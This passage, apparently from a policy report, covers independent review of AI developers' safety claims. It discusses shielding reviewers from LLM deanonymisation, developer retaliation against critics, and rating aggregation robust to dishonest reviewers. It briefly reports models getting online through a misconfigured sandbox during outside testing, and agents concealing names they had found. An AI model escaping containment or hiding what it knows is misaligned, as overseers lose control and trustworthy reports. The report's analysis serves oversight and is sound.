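3. **Day 9:** The developer replies that a safety filter had deliberately blocked 12 of the 60. An evaluator with access confirms this from the logs, and the triager corrects the number of time-outs to 48.
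4. **Day 16:** The reply period ends, and the operator publishes the objection as "untested", with the correction and the developer's reply.
5. **Day 17:** The triager sets the deciding result. The card already reports 14 failures and the statement allows 20, so more than six failures among the 48 would make it false.
6. **Day 24:** The evaluator reruns the 48 prompts on the same model version. The model refuses 39 and answers nine, which brings the total to 1,977 refusals, or 98.9%.
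7. **Day 25:** The operator changes the status to "confirmed: the statement is false as worded". The triager rejects the word "critical", because the refusal rate fell by less than half a percentage point.
8. **Day 30:** The objector appeals against the lower severity. A different triager upholds it and publishes the reasons, and the panel rates the statement again.

If the developer had refused access, the status would have been "untested: access refused". The operator could still have published the possible range, from 96.9% if the model had answered all 48 prompts to 99.3% if it had refused them all.

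## Keeping reviewers from being identified by their writing or by leaks

Reviewers can be identified even when their reviews are published without names. Someone may steal the record that links a person to a review, as happened at the ICLR 2026 conference. Language models can also now often work out who wrote a review from the text alone.

### The ICLR 2026 leak

ICLR runs its reviews on OpenReview, which stores the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (the officials who weigh the reviews) but hides them during review. According to ICLR (2025), the organisers learned on 27 November 2025 of a software flaw that could reveal those names. OpenReview fixed it about an hour later, but by then someone had copied the details of more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference's total, and the data was circulating online.

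The organisers stopped all editing of reviews that afternoon. Early the next morning, they found public comments on 600 papers naming the reviewers. People who were neither authors nor reviewers harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers also heard of attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers.

Nobody could be sure which scores this had affected. The flaw had existed for three weeks, and people may have been exploiting it since 11 November. ICLR therefore ended the discussion, restored every review and score to its state before the discussion began, and gave each paper a new area chair so that outsiders wouldn't know whom to pressure. Starting again with new reviewers would have been too much work, so the new chairs read the existing discussion and judged where it would have led. ICLR later found that acceptances had followed reviewers' opinions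 much as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the approach had worked.

These steps protected the decisions but couldn't make the reviewers anonymous again. The public copies that ICLR knew of were offline by 1 December, but anyone could have kept a private one. The flaw also exposed people at many other AI conferences, according to NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct*. ACL, which runs major conferences on language processing, threatened to ban people who used the data for several years. Such bans do little to deter outsiders, who were behind many of the incidents at ICLR, and would do even less to deter a contractor working for an AI developer.

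A breach at another review platform, HotCRP, did less damage. *Security notice 202601* (Kohler, 2026) reports that in January 2026 an attacker downloaded about 500 submitted papers but couldn't reach the names of authors or reviewers. But on the same day, researchers reported a second flaw that could have let an attacker run programs on the server, which might have exposed much more. Keeping reviewers' names out of a system altogether is therefore safer than relying on access rules within it.

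### How much a text gives away

An anonymous conference reviewer often has her own paper under review at the same time. In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) tested whether software could find that paper, which would narrow the reviewer down to its few authors. Their software compared the subject matter and style of a review with those of the candidate papers and of authors' replies to their own reviewers. A language model then reread the 20 closest matches.

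They tested this on 298 reviews, with a median of 414 candidate papers for each. The reviewer's own paper ranked first for 34.6% of reviews and in the top ten for 63.4%, compared with 5.3% for a random ranking. Using a stronger language model raised the first-place share to 56.4% and cost about 48 cents a review.

Wang and Luo took the reviews from F1000, a publishing platform where reviewers sign their names, and removed the names for the test. These reviewers had no reason to disguise their writing. F1000 also covers many disciplines, which probably makes candidates easier to tell apart than 400 AI safety specialists would be. The correct paper was always on the list, and a real conference could have thousands of candidates. Safety reviewers wouldn't usually have a paper under review in the same round, but a developer could compare their reviews with their published work.

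*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Fable 5.2 could name a reviewer from a single review, without web access or a list of candidates. The model was right for 55% of 15,136 reviews from the ICML 2020 conference. The reviews had never been public, and neither had the record of who wrote each one, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. Given the conference's public list of reviewers, it was right for 76% of a sample of 2,000 reviews. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers weren't on the list.

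The risk was greatest for well-known people. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar, but none by people it rated as unfamiliar. The publications that help an issuer confirm someone's expertise can also help a model identify their writing. On newer public texts, the model was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence. A developer could act only on confident guesses, but it would still sometimes punish the wrong person.

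### What rewriting can hide

AI rewriting hides a reviewer's style much better than her expertise. When Wang and Luo had a language model rewrite reviews in neutral academic English, it removed 60% of the identifying information in their style but less than 3% of that in their subject matter. A reviewer who always asks about the same weakness in virology tests could therefore still be recognized after her review is rewritten.

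Stronger methods also remove some of the content. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) compares several of these methods on 53 interviews with people whom AI agents had identified by searching the web.

| Method | Tested on | Identified before | Identified after | Content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light AI edit | Reviews, Wang and Luo | 63.4% in the top ten | 56.7% | Nearly all, on a similarity score |
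| Heavy AI rewrite | Reviews, Wang and Luo | 63.4% in the top ten | 49.7% | Nearly all, on a similarity score |
| AI paraphrase meant to hide style | Private reviews, Desai and colleagues | About 41% named | About 15% | Not measured |
| Removing names and other direct identifiers | Interviews, Li and colleagues | 53 of 53 | 26–40 | 96% |
| Dedicated rewriting tool | Interviews, Li and colleagues | 53 of 53 | 0–7 | 72–76% |
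| Heavy random changes to words | Interviews, Li and colleagues | 53 of 53 | 0 | None |

The paraphrase may have worked better in Desai and colleagues' test because the models had no list of candidates. A developer would often have one, since it could guess who was qualified to review its claims. The dedicated tool protected most people but removed a quarter of the content, which in a safety objection could include the reason the objection was right.

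Reviews that a detector had flagged as AI-generated were the hardest to trace, and models identified the author of only 1–4% of them. But if the AI model supplied the ideas as well as the wording, such a review contains little of the expert judgement the operator is paying for.

### What to publish

The rating form already records most of what readers need in numbers and fixed answers, so the operator can limit free text to one short box for each objection. The operator can also tell reviewers not to mention their own papers, past jobs or named projects. Among public reviews in Desai and colleagues' study, Fable 5.2 identified 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't.

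Even one paragraph about a person's research can help identify them. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave language models only a paper's title and abstract and asked which of five researchers in the same field had written it. The better model was right 42% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. Twenty graduate researchers were right 11% of the time, which is below chance and therefore a poor benchmark for human ability. The study tested two older models and concerned authors, not reviewers.

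For anonymous reviewers, the operator should go further and replace individual texts with one panel summary written by an editor. This changes the earlier advice to publish the text of every review. Signed reviews can still appear in full, but anonymous objections should appear in the editor's words. In this invented example, a biologist writes:

> When I ran the Leeds training lab, I found that half of new students fail at the drying step, which the test doesn't cover.

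The editor might change this to:

> The test leaves out practical problems that beginners often meet in a laboratory.

The new version doesn't reveal where she worked, but it also omits the "half of new students" figure that made her point convincing. The editor should look for a public source for that figure before cutting it.

Desai and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that summaries help hide reviewers' identities. Fable 5.2 named the writers of 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, which sum up a paper's other reviews. But two people had written all the meta-reviews, and the model was trying to identify those two, not the reviewers whose points they summarised. A panel summary removes the reviewers' writing styles but still contains their ideas.

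An editor could also soften or misunderstand criticism, so each reviewer should check the draft summary anonymously and be able to add a one-line correction. At $100 an hour, four hours of the editor's time and 15 minutes of checking by each of seven reviewers would cost $575, about 5% of the $11,200 for the reviews. The editor should also reword objections before the other reviewers and the developer see them, because those readers are the most likely to recognise who wrote them.

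**Delayed release.** Wang and Luo's method works only if both the reviews and the candidate papers are public while reviewing is under way. If the operator publishes nothing until the final ratings are in, nobody can use published text to identify a reviewer in time to pressure her to change her rating. Releasing several panels' summaries together on a fixed date each month also makes it harder to match a review to one person's holidays or travel.

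But delay is a serious problem when millions of people are already using the model, so the operator should publish the final ratings immediately and hold back only the text. Urgent objections that readers can check themselves should go through the public objection process instead of waiting for the monthly release.

Delaying publication doesn't stop better models from identifying a review's author later. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out less than two months earlier. The operator can't withdraw every copy of a published review, so it should publish as little of an anonymous reviewer's own writing as possible.

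**Reviewers should not keep the same pseudonym across long texts**, because each new text gives people more to compare. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) split Reddit users' film discussions into two sets and had language models match them. At a threshold where 90% of the proposed matches were correct, the models matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

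Researchers also gave an AI agent profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, with names and direct links removed. The agent identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were correct. These users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they had probably been less careful than a reviewer who feared being identified. But each search cost only $1 to $4, which any developer could afford.

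Reviewers can still use a lasting pseudonym for numerical ratings, subject to the earlier limits on how many people could have produced their rating record. Their objections should appear only in the panel summary, without a pseudonym. Readers then can't follow one reviewer's arguments over time, but the operator can weight her ratings by her record.

### What to store

Stored reviews and logs can still leak after nobody needs them, so the operator should delete reviewers' original texts and drafts, including backup copies, when the appeal period ends. Email is easy to forget, but a message thanking someone for reviewing claim 14 recreates the link between her name and her review in both her mailbox and the sender's.

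An operator that deletes the original reviews should still keep each round's ratings and the editor's summary, without names, so that it can undo tampering. ICLR could restore its reviews only because it still had the earlier versions. But once the original reviews are deleted, nobody can investigate them if evidence of misconduct emerges years later.

The records that remain should be split between the registrar, which knows the names, and the operator, which doesn't. If a reviewer's name must be held in escrow, the file linking it to her code number should stay offline, encrypted so that two bodies must agree to open it. This slows investigations and means paying for security at more than one organisation. It also fails if someone breaches both, or if a court orders both to cooperate. But a single central store is expensive to protect too. After the OpenReview leak, ICML announced in *To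 Our Reviewers* (2025) that it was doubling its donation to the platform to pay for more staff, better security audits and a bug bounty.

Connection records can also expose people. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which researchers recovered the internet addresses behind 66% of posts on an anonymous forum for economists by exploiting a weakness in how the forum generated usernames. An operator should follow PubPeer's practice of not logging these addresses, and it shouldn't use them to generate anything it publishes. Reviewers should avoid their employer's computers and connect through an anonymity network such as Tor.

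Tor is slower than an ordinary connection, and some workplaces block it. It is also vulnerable to attack. *On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services (Extended Version)* (2026) describes attacks that use traffic records to locate services hosted on Tor. Earlier anonymity networks were not widely adopted because of their long delays, according to *De-anonymisation attacks on Tor* (2020). A review, however, doesn't need to arrive immediately, so a reviewer's software could hold it for a random number of hours, which would make it harder to match to her online activity.

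### Testing a review before publication

Before the operator publishes a summary, someone should check whether language models can identify the reviewers from it. The operator can't do this well, because it doesn't know who wrote the reviews and so can't tell whether a model's guess is right. The test would also create a list of suspected reviewers that someone could steal.

Each reviewer should therefore run the test herself, first on her own objections and then on the panel summary. Her software would prompt several models for a list of likely authors and delete the answers after she had read them. The test should count as failed if her name appears anywhere on a list, because even ten likely authors is far fewer than the suggested minimum of 50. If she fails, she can remove details, ask for broader wording or withdraw the objection.

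Testing whether a review reveals its author takes more than one model. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people and had AI agents try to identify those people. They then masked names and similar details in a sample of the interviews whose subjects the agents had identified. At least one agent still identified the subject in 85% of them. A model's refusal to name the author also doesn't show that the review is anonymous. When Wen and Li told the agents to protect privacy, 37% of the answers that withheld a name came from agents that had already found it.

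A reviewer who pastes criticism of Anthropic into Claude sends it to Anthropic before publication. She could instead run an open-weight model on her own computer, but it may be much worse at the task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash identified about 5% of the ICML reviewers, compared with 55% for Fable 5.2. A reasonable compromise is to start with a local model, then use strong models from companies that have no stake in the claim and have agreed not to keep the text. The operator could provide a shared account so that requests don't carry a reviewer's name.

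If a reviewer passes the test, it means only that the models she used that day couldn't identify her. The operator should tell reviewers this before they join. It should also refuse to confirm or deny anyone's guess about who wrote a review, because denying the wrong guesses would gradually reveal the right name.

### Evidence that only a few people know

None of these measures can hide the source of a fact that only a few people know. Suppose a developer's biological weapons filter was off for one weekend, only six engineers knew, and one of them reports it in a perfectly anonymised review. The developer can question all six without analysing her writing style. Her anonymity set is at most six, however large the reviewer pool.

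The details that would let others verify the reviewer's claim also identify her, so making the statement vaguer doesn't solve the problem. "The safeguards may not always have been active" could have come from hundreds of people, but nobody can check it and the developer can easily deny it.

Expert knowledge can also identify a reviewer, even when it isn't secret. In one of Desai and colleagues' examples, Fable 5.2 named a reviewer partly from an observation about income and wellbeing that only a few specialists would make. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 redacted interviews with scientists to specific publications. The interviews didn't include names, but few people had done the research the scientists described.

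The engineer may find public evidence that supports the same objection. If she can't, an evaluator with access could check the filter's records for the whole year as part of a routine audit, since asking about only that weekend would point to the six engineers. Even a broad audit might make the developer suspicious if it began soon after a dispute with one of them. If the evidence can't wait for a routine audit, she should get legal advice before reporting it and assume that the developer will identify her.

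## Limiting what a developer can do to its critics

Reviewers who sign their reviews or lose their anonymity may face retaliation from a developer that controls their access to its models and can afford far more lawyers than they can. An operator can't stop every kind of retaliation, but it can make most kinds slower, more expensive or more visible.

### What companies have done to critics

Companies' actions are often well documented, but their motives are usually in dispute.

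| Means | Status | Example | Company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending an evaluator's access | Feared | Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, but expanded it months after METR called its evidence inadequate | None needed |
| Account ban | Documented in AI | Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image model reproduced film stills | Its terms forbid attempts to infringe copyright |
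| Non-disparagement terms | Documented in AI | OpenAI's exit agreements, until 2024 | It said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares |
| Control over publication | Documented in AI | In 2020 Google told the researcher Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of language models or remove its staff's names | The paper fell short of its standards, and she resigned (she says Google fired her) |
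| Lost job | Documented in AI, motive disputed | OpenAI dismissed an executive in January 2026 | The dismissal had nothing to do with her objections |
| Lost funding | Documented elsewhere, motive disputed | In 2017 a think tank funded by Google dropped a team that had praised an EU fine on Google | Google denied any role, and the think tank blamed the team leader's conduct |
| Subpoena | Documented in AI, purpose disputed | OpenAI's demands to nonprofits in 2025 | It was looking for links to Elon Musk |
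| Defamation suit | Documented elsewhere | The PubPeer and Data Colada cases below | The plaintiffs were scientists, not companies |

The OpenAI agreements became public because one employee refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares in 2024 by rejecting a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Anthropic renounced such clauses in its severance agreements that July. Meta still enforces such a clause against its former policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams. According to the Future of Life Institute, an emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting her memoir, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta says she broke an agreement she signed when she left. Her book is not about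 AI safety, but the same kind of clause could silence a former employee who joins a review panel.

Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal in January shows how hard it is to prove a motive. She had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, and OpenAI fired her within weeks, citing sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She denies discriminating, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Retaliation claims can also fail, as when a British tribunal judge dismissed all three claims from a Google sales employee who said the company had punished her for reporting a manager. An operator should therefore record retaliation claims as accusations, next to the company's answer.

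A subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, can burden people whom nobody has accused of anything. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI served two in August 2025, one on the AI safety nonprofit Encode and one on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Encode had criticised OpenAI's restructuring and helped draft California's SB 53. In an account quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin said a sheriff's deputy came to his door at dinner time with a demand for his private communications about the bill. OpenAI also asked about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk, who was suing the company. Calvin called this intimidation and said that Musk had never funded Encode.

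OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, and that serving papers through a sheriff was standard, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, and some said insurers had since refused to cover them, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. A review operator should expect a subpoena too, perhaps in a dispute between two developers unrelated to its ratings.

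### Who may publish what

Developers have some control over critics through their contracts with evaluators. The Future of Life Institute asked companies in late 2025, and again in 2026, what outside testers could publish about their models. The answers are self-reported.

| Developer | Terms in late 2025 | Terms in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testers may publish freely about a released model but need approval to publish results from before release | The same |
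| Anthropic | Testers may publish after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted their work | The same |
| Google DeepMind | The company publishes its own summary and has the final say | The same |
| xAI | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction | None stated |
| Z.ai | Testers may publish freely once the model is out | No outside testing before release |
| Meta | None stated | None stated |

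The terms have hardly changed, except that the most permissive arrangement has disappeared because Z.ai commissioned no outside tests of its newer model. Google DeepMind shortened its longest period of outside access before release from 3–5 weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2–3 weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A developer that has the right to review a report can use it to delay publication, and a tester who hopes for another contract may soften a draft before the company sees it. Company review doesn't always change a report, however. METR said it didn't change its conclusions or tone when OpenAI reviewed its report on GPT-5. OpenAI describes its confidentiality and publication terms in *Strengthening safety with external testing*, so readers can judge them.

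Reviewers who read only public documents and test only released models don't have to sign any of these contracts, and the operator should limit most of the pool to that work. Someone who already tests for a developer under a confidentiality agreement should stay off panels about that developer, since even a bare rating might draw on what she saw under contract.

### Two lawsuits against critics of research

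Fazlul Sarkar, a cancer researcher at Wayne State University in Michigan, lost a job offer in 2014 after someone circulated PubPeer comments about similar-looking images in his papers. He sued the unknown commenters for defamation and asked the court to make PubPeer identify them. The trial judge protected all but one of them in 2015, and the Michigan Court of Appeals protected that one in December 2016. American law treats anonymous speech as free speech, so a plaintiff must show a workable claim before a court will unmask anyone. The appeals court found that the comments didn't support such a claim. Wayne State's investigation found that Sarkar had committed misconduct.

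The commenters waited more than two years to learn whether their names would be revealed. The American Civil Liberties Union helped PubPeer, but a new review operator can't count on similar help.

In June 2023 three behavioural scientists published four posts on their blog, Data Colada, arguing that someone had tampered with the data in papers by Francesca Gino, a professor at Harvard Business School. Harvard placed her on unpaid leave. In August she sued Harvard and the three bloggers for at least $25 million, alleging defamation among other things. She denies falsifying data.

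A federal judge dismissed all of Francesca Gino's claims against the Data Colada bloggers in September 2024. He held that the First Amendment protected their posts because they drew conclusions from evidence they had shown to readers. Part of her contract claim against Harvard survived. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. The bloggers won at an early stage, but it still took 13 months, and supporters raised more than $300,000 for their defence.

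Both rulings favour critics who show their evidence, so a reviewer who writes "these two totals differ, so the refusal rate is wrong" is much safer than one who writes "the company lied". But both cases were American, and in England a defendant who relies on truth has to prove it, which is harder when the evidence is on the developer's servers. A developer can also frighten off future reviewers by suing, even if it loses.

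### Which laws protect an outsider

Most whistleblower laws protect people who learned something through their work for a company, so they do little for a university biologist who has read its system card.

| Law or proposal | Whom it protects | What they may report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | In force since January 2026 |
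| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, job applicants and people who help them | Breaches of the AI Act | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI companies' employees | A substantial and specific danger to the public or national security, even if legal | US Senate bill, May 2025 |
| Amendment to the US defence bill | Employees and contractors | Nearly the same | Proposed in June 2026 |
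| FTC whistleblower bill | People reporting on a current or former workplace | Wrongdoing at firms under the Federal Trade Commission | Introduced in October 2026 |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic danger. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the danger must be one that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what happened to their reports. Illinois's SB 315 has similar wording.

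Sayidali and colleagues prefer the Senate bill because many of the most serious AI risks are not yet illegal. No general federal whistleblower law covers private companies, and most state laws cover only reports of legal violations. The newest bill, announced by Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky in *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), also covers only workplaces.

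The EU directive offers the broadest protection. It can cover an evaluator under contract with a developer and excuse someone who had to break a confidentiality agreement to report a breach. Since November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office has also run an encrypted channel where people with a professional link to a model's developer can report breaches anonymously. The directive's protection against retaliation didn't extend to the AI Act until August 2026, so using the channel before then was riskier. The directive wouldn't normally cover a reviewer with no working relationship to the developer.

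An outsider gets more help from laws against SLAPPs, lawsuits meant to silence public criticism. In California, a defendant can ask for early dismissal, and the plaintiff must then show a probability of winning for the case to continue. A successful defendant can recover legal fees. An EU directive that member states had to write into national law by May 2026 provides for early dismissal of clearly unfounded claims in cross-border cases. Neither law stops a developer from closing a critic's account or ending a consulting contract.

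### Safe-harbour promises

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who follow stated rules. Longpre and Appel explain that testers want one because many companies' terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and these bans, read broadly, could cover ordinary safety tests. They propose that a developer take no legal action unless it has evidence that the researcher broke its published rules.

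Developers' existing promises are narrower. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta's safe harbour protects only researchers who act in good faith and fully comply with its bug-bounty terms, and the bounty covers only privacy and security flaws. Google lets researchers choose when to publish but expects advance notice, even for flaws it doesn't fix. xAI excludes model behaviour from its bounty. People in Anthropic's private bounty must sign a confidentiality agreement, although they may say that the programme exists and that they take part.

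A developer that promises not to sue a researcher can still ban the researcher's account. A 2024 proposal led by Longpre therefore asked developers to make two commitments, not to sue over good-faith research and not to suspend accounts for it. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established practices, so auditors could still be liable for careless damage. An operator should ask every developer to sign both commitments, and should publish the names of those that refuse.

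### Defences to set up before a dispute

Access is safest when the developer can't withdraw it as a favour. Today's one-off contracts let developers influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication, as Brundage and colleagues found. Where a panel needs non-public access, the operator's contract should include these terms:

- Access lasts for a fixed period, such as a year, and renewal can't depend on ratings.
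- The developer may end it early only for a listed reason, which it must give in writing.
- An arbitrator whom both sides chose in advance settles disputes, and access continues in the meantime unless there is a security risk.

The operator should hold the accounts itself and share them among reviewers, so that a developer can't cut off one critic without cutting off the whole panel.

The legal rights of access that exist or are coming belong to evaluators and auditors. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give independent evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources, according to the Future of Life Institute. The companies may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission. However, a company can skip outside evaluation if its model has already been shown to be as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.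 Under Illinois's SB 315, large developers would have to hire an auditor every year from 2028, hand over unredacted documents and pay a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict. A House bill also proposes audits (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). An anonymous panel would benefit indirectly, from whatever those auditors publish.

The operator should publish ratings and summaries in its own name, so that a developer's first target is an organisation with lawyers. This increases the operator's legal risk. American law generally protects a website from liability for what its users write, but not for what the site writes itself, and the operator becomes the author when an editor rewrites objections to hide the reviewers' writing style. The operator should have a lawyer read each summary before publication. It should also be a separate legal entity, so that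 losing a case can't ruin a parent university or charity.

The operator also needs a defence fund. Suppose it publishes 50 ratings a year, and each has a 2% chance of leading to a suit that costs $300,000 to defend. The expected cost is 50 × 0.02 × $300,000 = $300,000 a year, or $6,000 per rating, which is more than half the $11,200 cost of seven careful reviews. If suits are independent of one another, a reserve of $600,000 would be too small in about 8% of years. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has enough experience to estimate the real ones. Given what happened to the nonprofits, the operator should buy insurance before its first controversial rating. The fund should also pay for a reviewer's own lawyer, who can bill it by case number without revealing the reviewer's name.

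Keeping records abroad gives limited protection, because an American court can order an American operator to produce files that it controls in another country. The escrow body should therefore be a separate organisation, based where courts demand evidence before unmasking a critic, and without staff or property in the countries where developers are most likely to sue.

Finally, the operator should keep a public register of withdrawn access, with the date, the developer's reason and the ratings published beforehand. A pattern of withdrawals can suggest retaliation even though a single one proves little. Suppose ten evaluators gave a developer harsh verdicts and ten gave favourable ones, and within a year six of the harsh group and one of the favourable group lost access. If verdicts had no bearing on who lost access, at least six of the seven withdrawals would fall on the harsh group about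 3% of the time. The harsh evaluators might still have broken more rules, so the register must include the reasons. The operator should report withdrawals from shared panel accounts without naming the reviewers who used them.

### What developers can fairly worry about

A developer needs to be able to stop a tester's access at once when outside testing goes wrong. OpenAI reported that Irregular, a company that tests its models for hacking ability, had misconfigured an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and the models got online. The contract could let the developer suspend access for ten working days while an independent engineer decides whether the fault was real and how to fix it. If the developer fails to show a fault, access resumes and the register records the suspension.

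To limit leaks of confidential material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive information, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. That agreement should list what is secret, end on a fixed date and exempt reports to public authorities. Otherwise the developer could treat anything embarrassing as confidential.

False accusations can damage a company even after a correction. Besides its right of reply, the developer should have a complaints procedure run by an officer who took no part in the rating. The developer would identify the sentence it disputes and supply its evidence, and the officer would have 15 working days to uphold, correct or withdraw the sentence. If a reviewer invented evidence, the escrow body would end her membership without telling the developer who she was. In return, developers that join the system should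 agree to use this procedure before they sue.

Developers can reasonably fear that a competitor is secretly influencing the review, since a competitor would gain from a bad rating. Kwon gave this kind of reason for OpenAI's subpoenas, and a better procedure would make such demands harder to justify. The operator should publish a list of its donors and refuse money from developers except through the common pool. A developer that suspects a competitor is paying a reviewer can send its evidence to the escrow body, which checks the whole panel and answers only "the rating stands" or "we have recalculated it".

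Even that answer could reveal a reviewer's identity if a developer submitted one suspected name after another and watched for a change. The escrow body should therefore accept complaints about a type of payment or employer, never about a named person, and announce all its findings together on a fixed day each quarter.

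## Combining the ratings and testing the result under attack

The operator has to combine the final ratings into a result that a few dishonest reviewers can't control. Suppose seven reviewers estimate the probability that a claim is true. Five are honest and answer 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.35. The other two secretly work for the developer and both answer 0.95.

### One panel, six results

A trimmed mean drops an equal number of the highest and lowest ratings and averages the rest. To find a weighted median, the operator sorts the ratings from lowest to highest and adds up the reviewers' weights in that order until the sum passes half the total weight. The rating at that point is the weighted median. The honest reviewers in the table all have weight 1.

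| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.30 / 7 | 0.47 |
| Trimmed mean, one rating off each end | 2.15 / 5 | 0.43 |
| Trimmed mean, two off each end | 0.95 / 3 | 0.32 |
| Median | Fourth of seven | 0.30 |
| Weighted median, attackers at weight 3 | The total is 5 of 11 at 0.35, short of half | 0.95 |
| Weighted median, weights capped at 2 | The total is 5 of 9 at 0.35, past half | 0.35 |

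The mean of 0.47 matches nobody's opinion. A trimmed mean works only if the operator trims at least as many ratings as there are attackers, and the operator can't know how many there are. The median is safer but wastes some information when everyone is honest. If reviewers' errors follow a bell curve, the median of seven ratings is about as accurate as the mean of five.

Weighting reviewers by their track record can remove the median's protection against a dishonest minority. Two attackers on a panel of seven are 29% of the reviewers, but if they hold 55% of the weight, they can set the weighted median. They may have earned that weight by rating accurately for two years before lying about one important claim.

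A weighted median resists attackers only while they hold less than half the total weight. In the worst case, every attacker has the maximum weight and every honest reviewer has weight 1, so a panel of *n* people with *k* attackers is safe only if the cap on weights is below (n − k)/k. For a panel of seven, the cap must be below 2.5 to resist two attackers and below 1.33 to resist three, so a cap of 2 wouldn't stop three.

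A cap of 2 is still reasonable. It gives up little accuracy, since performance weights removed only about 12% of the remaining error in Cooke's tests, and fully anonymous reviewers can have only two different weights anyway. The operator should publish the unweighted median next to the weighted one. A wide gap between them means the result depends on a few people's reputations.

### How Community Notes looks for agreement

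Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write short notes on misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula that predicts the rating of note *n* by user *u*:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

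Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is the user's generosity and iₙ is the note's helpfulness. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a single line, which typically corresponds to political orientation. The algorithm searches for the values that best fit all the ratings. X shows a note to everyone only if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes further checks.

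Suppose μ is 0.2, all users are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and each user's fᵤ is either +0.5 or −0.5. Ninety users at +0.5 rate a note helpful, and ten at −0.5 rate it not helpful. In a simple vote, the note would get 90%. But the model fits every rating exactly with iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = 1, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The note's helpfulness, iₙ, is below 0.40, so the note stays hidden. If both groups had found it helpful, iₙ would be 0.8 and fₙ would be 0.

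According to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero, as if each note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. A note whose ratings point to a helpfulness of 0.5 therefore needs 36 ratings to reach the 0.40 threshold. Laprevotte found that about a third of the unpublished notes that failed only this threshold would pass with more ratings like those they already had.

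### Accuracy and speed

The notes X publishes seem accurate, at least on one medical topic. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But X published only 10.7% of the notes users wrote between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256).

Publication is also slow. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 15.3 hours between a post and its first helpful note. On health topics, 87.9% of notes never collected enough votes for a verdict, according to *Beyond the Crowd* (2025). Verdicts can also change. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined 43,782 notes that X had displayed by July 2024 and found that 30.2% later disappeared.

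The shortage of raters is getting worse. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submissions grew 1.59-fold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. AI-written objections could overload safety reviewers in the same way.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were truly helpful. When every user rated every note, the algorithm failed to publish 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse as on X, it failed to publish more than 40% of them under every condition tested, even though all the raters were honest.

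### How to fake agreement

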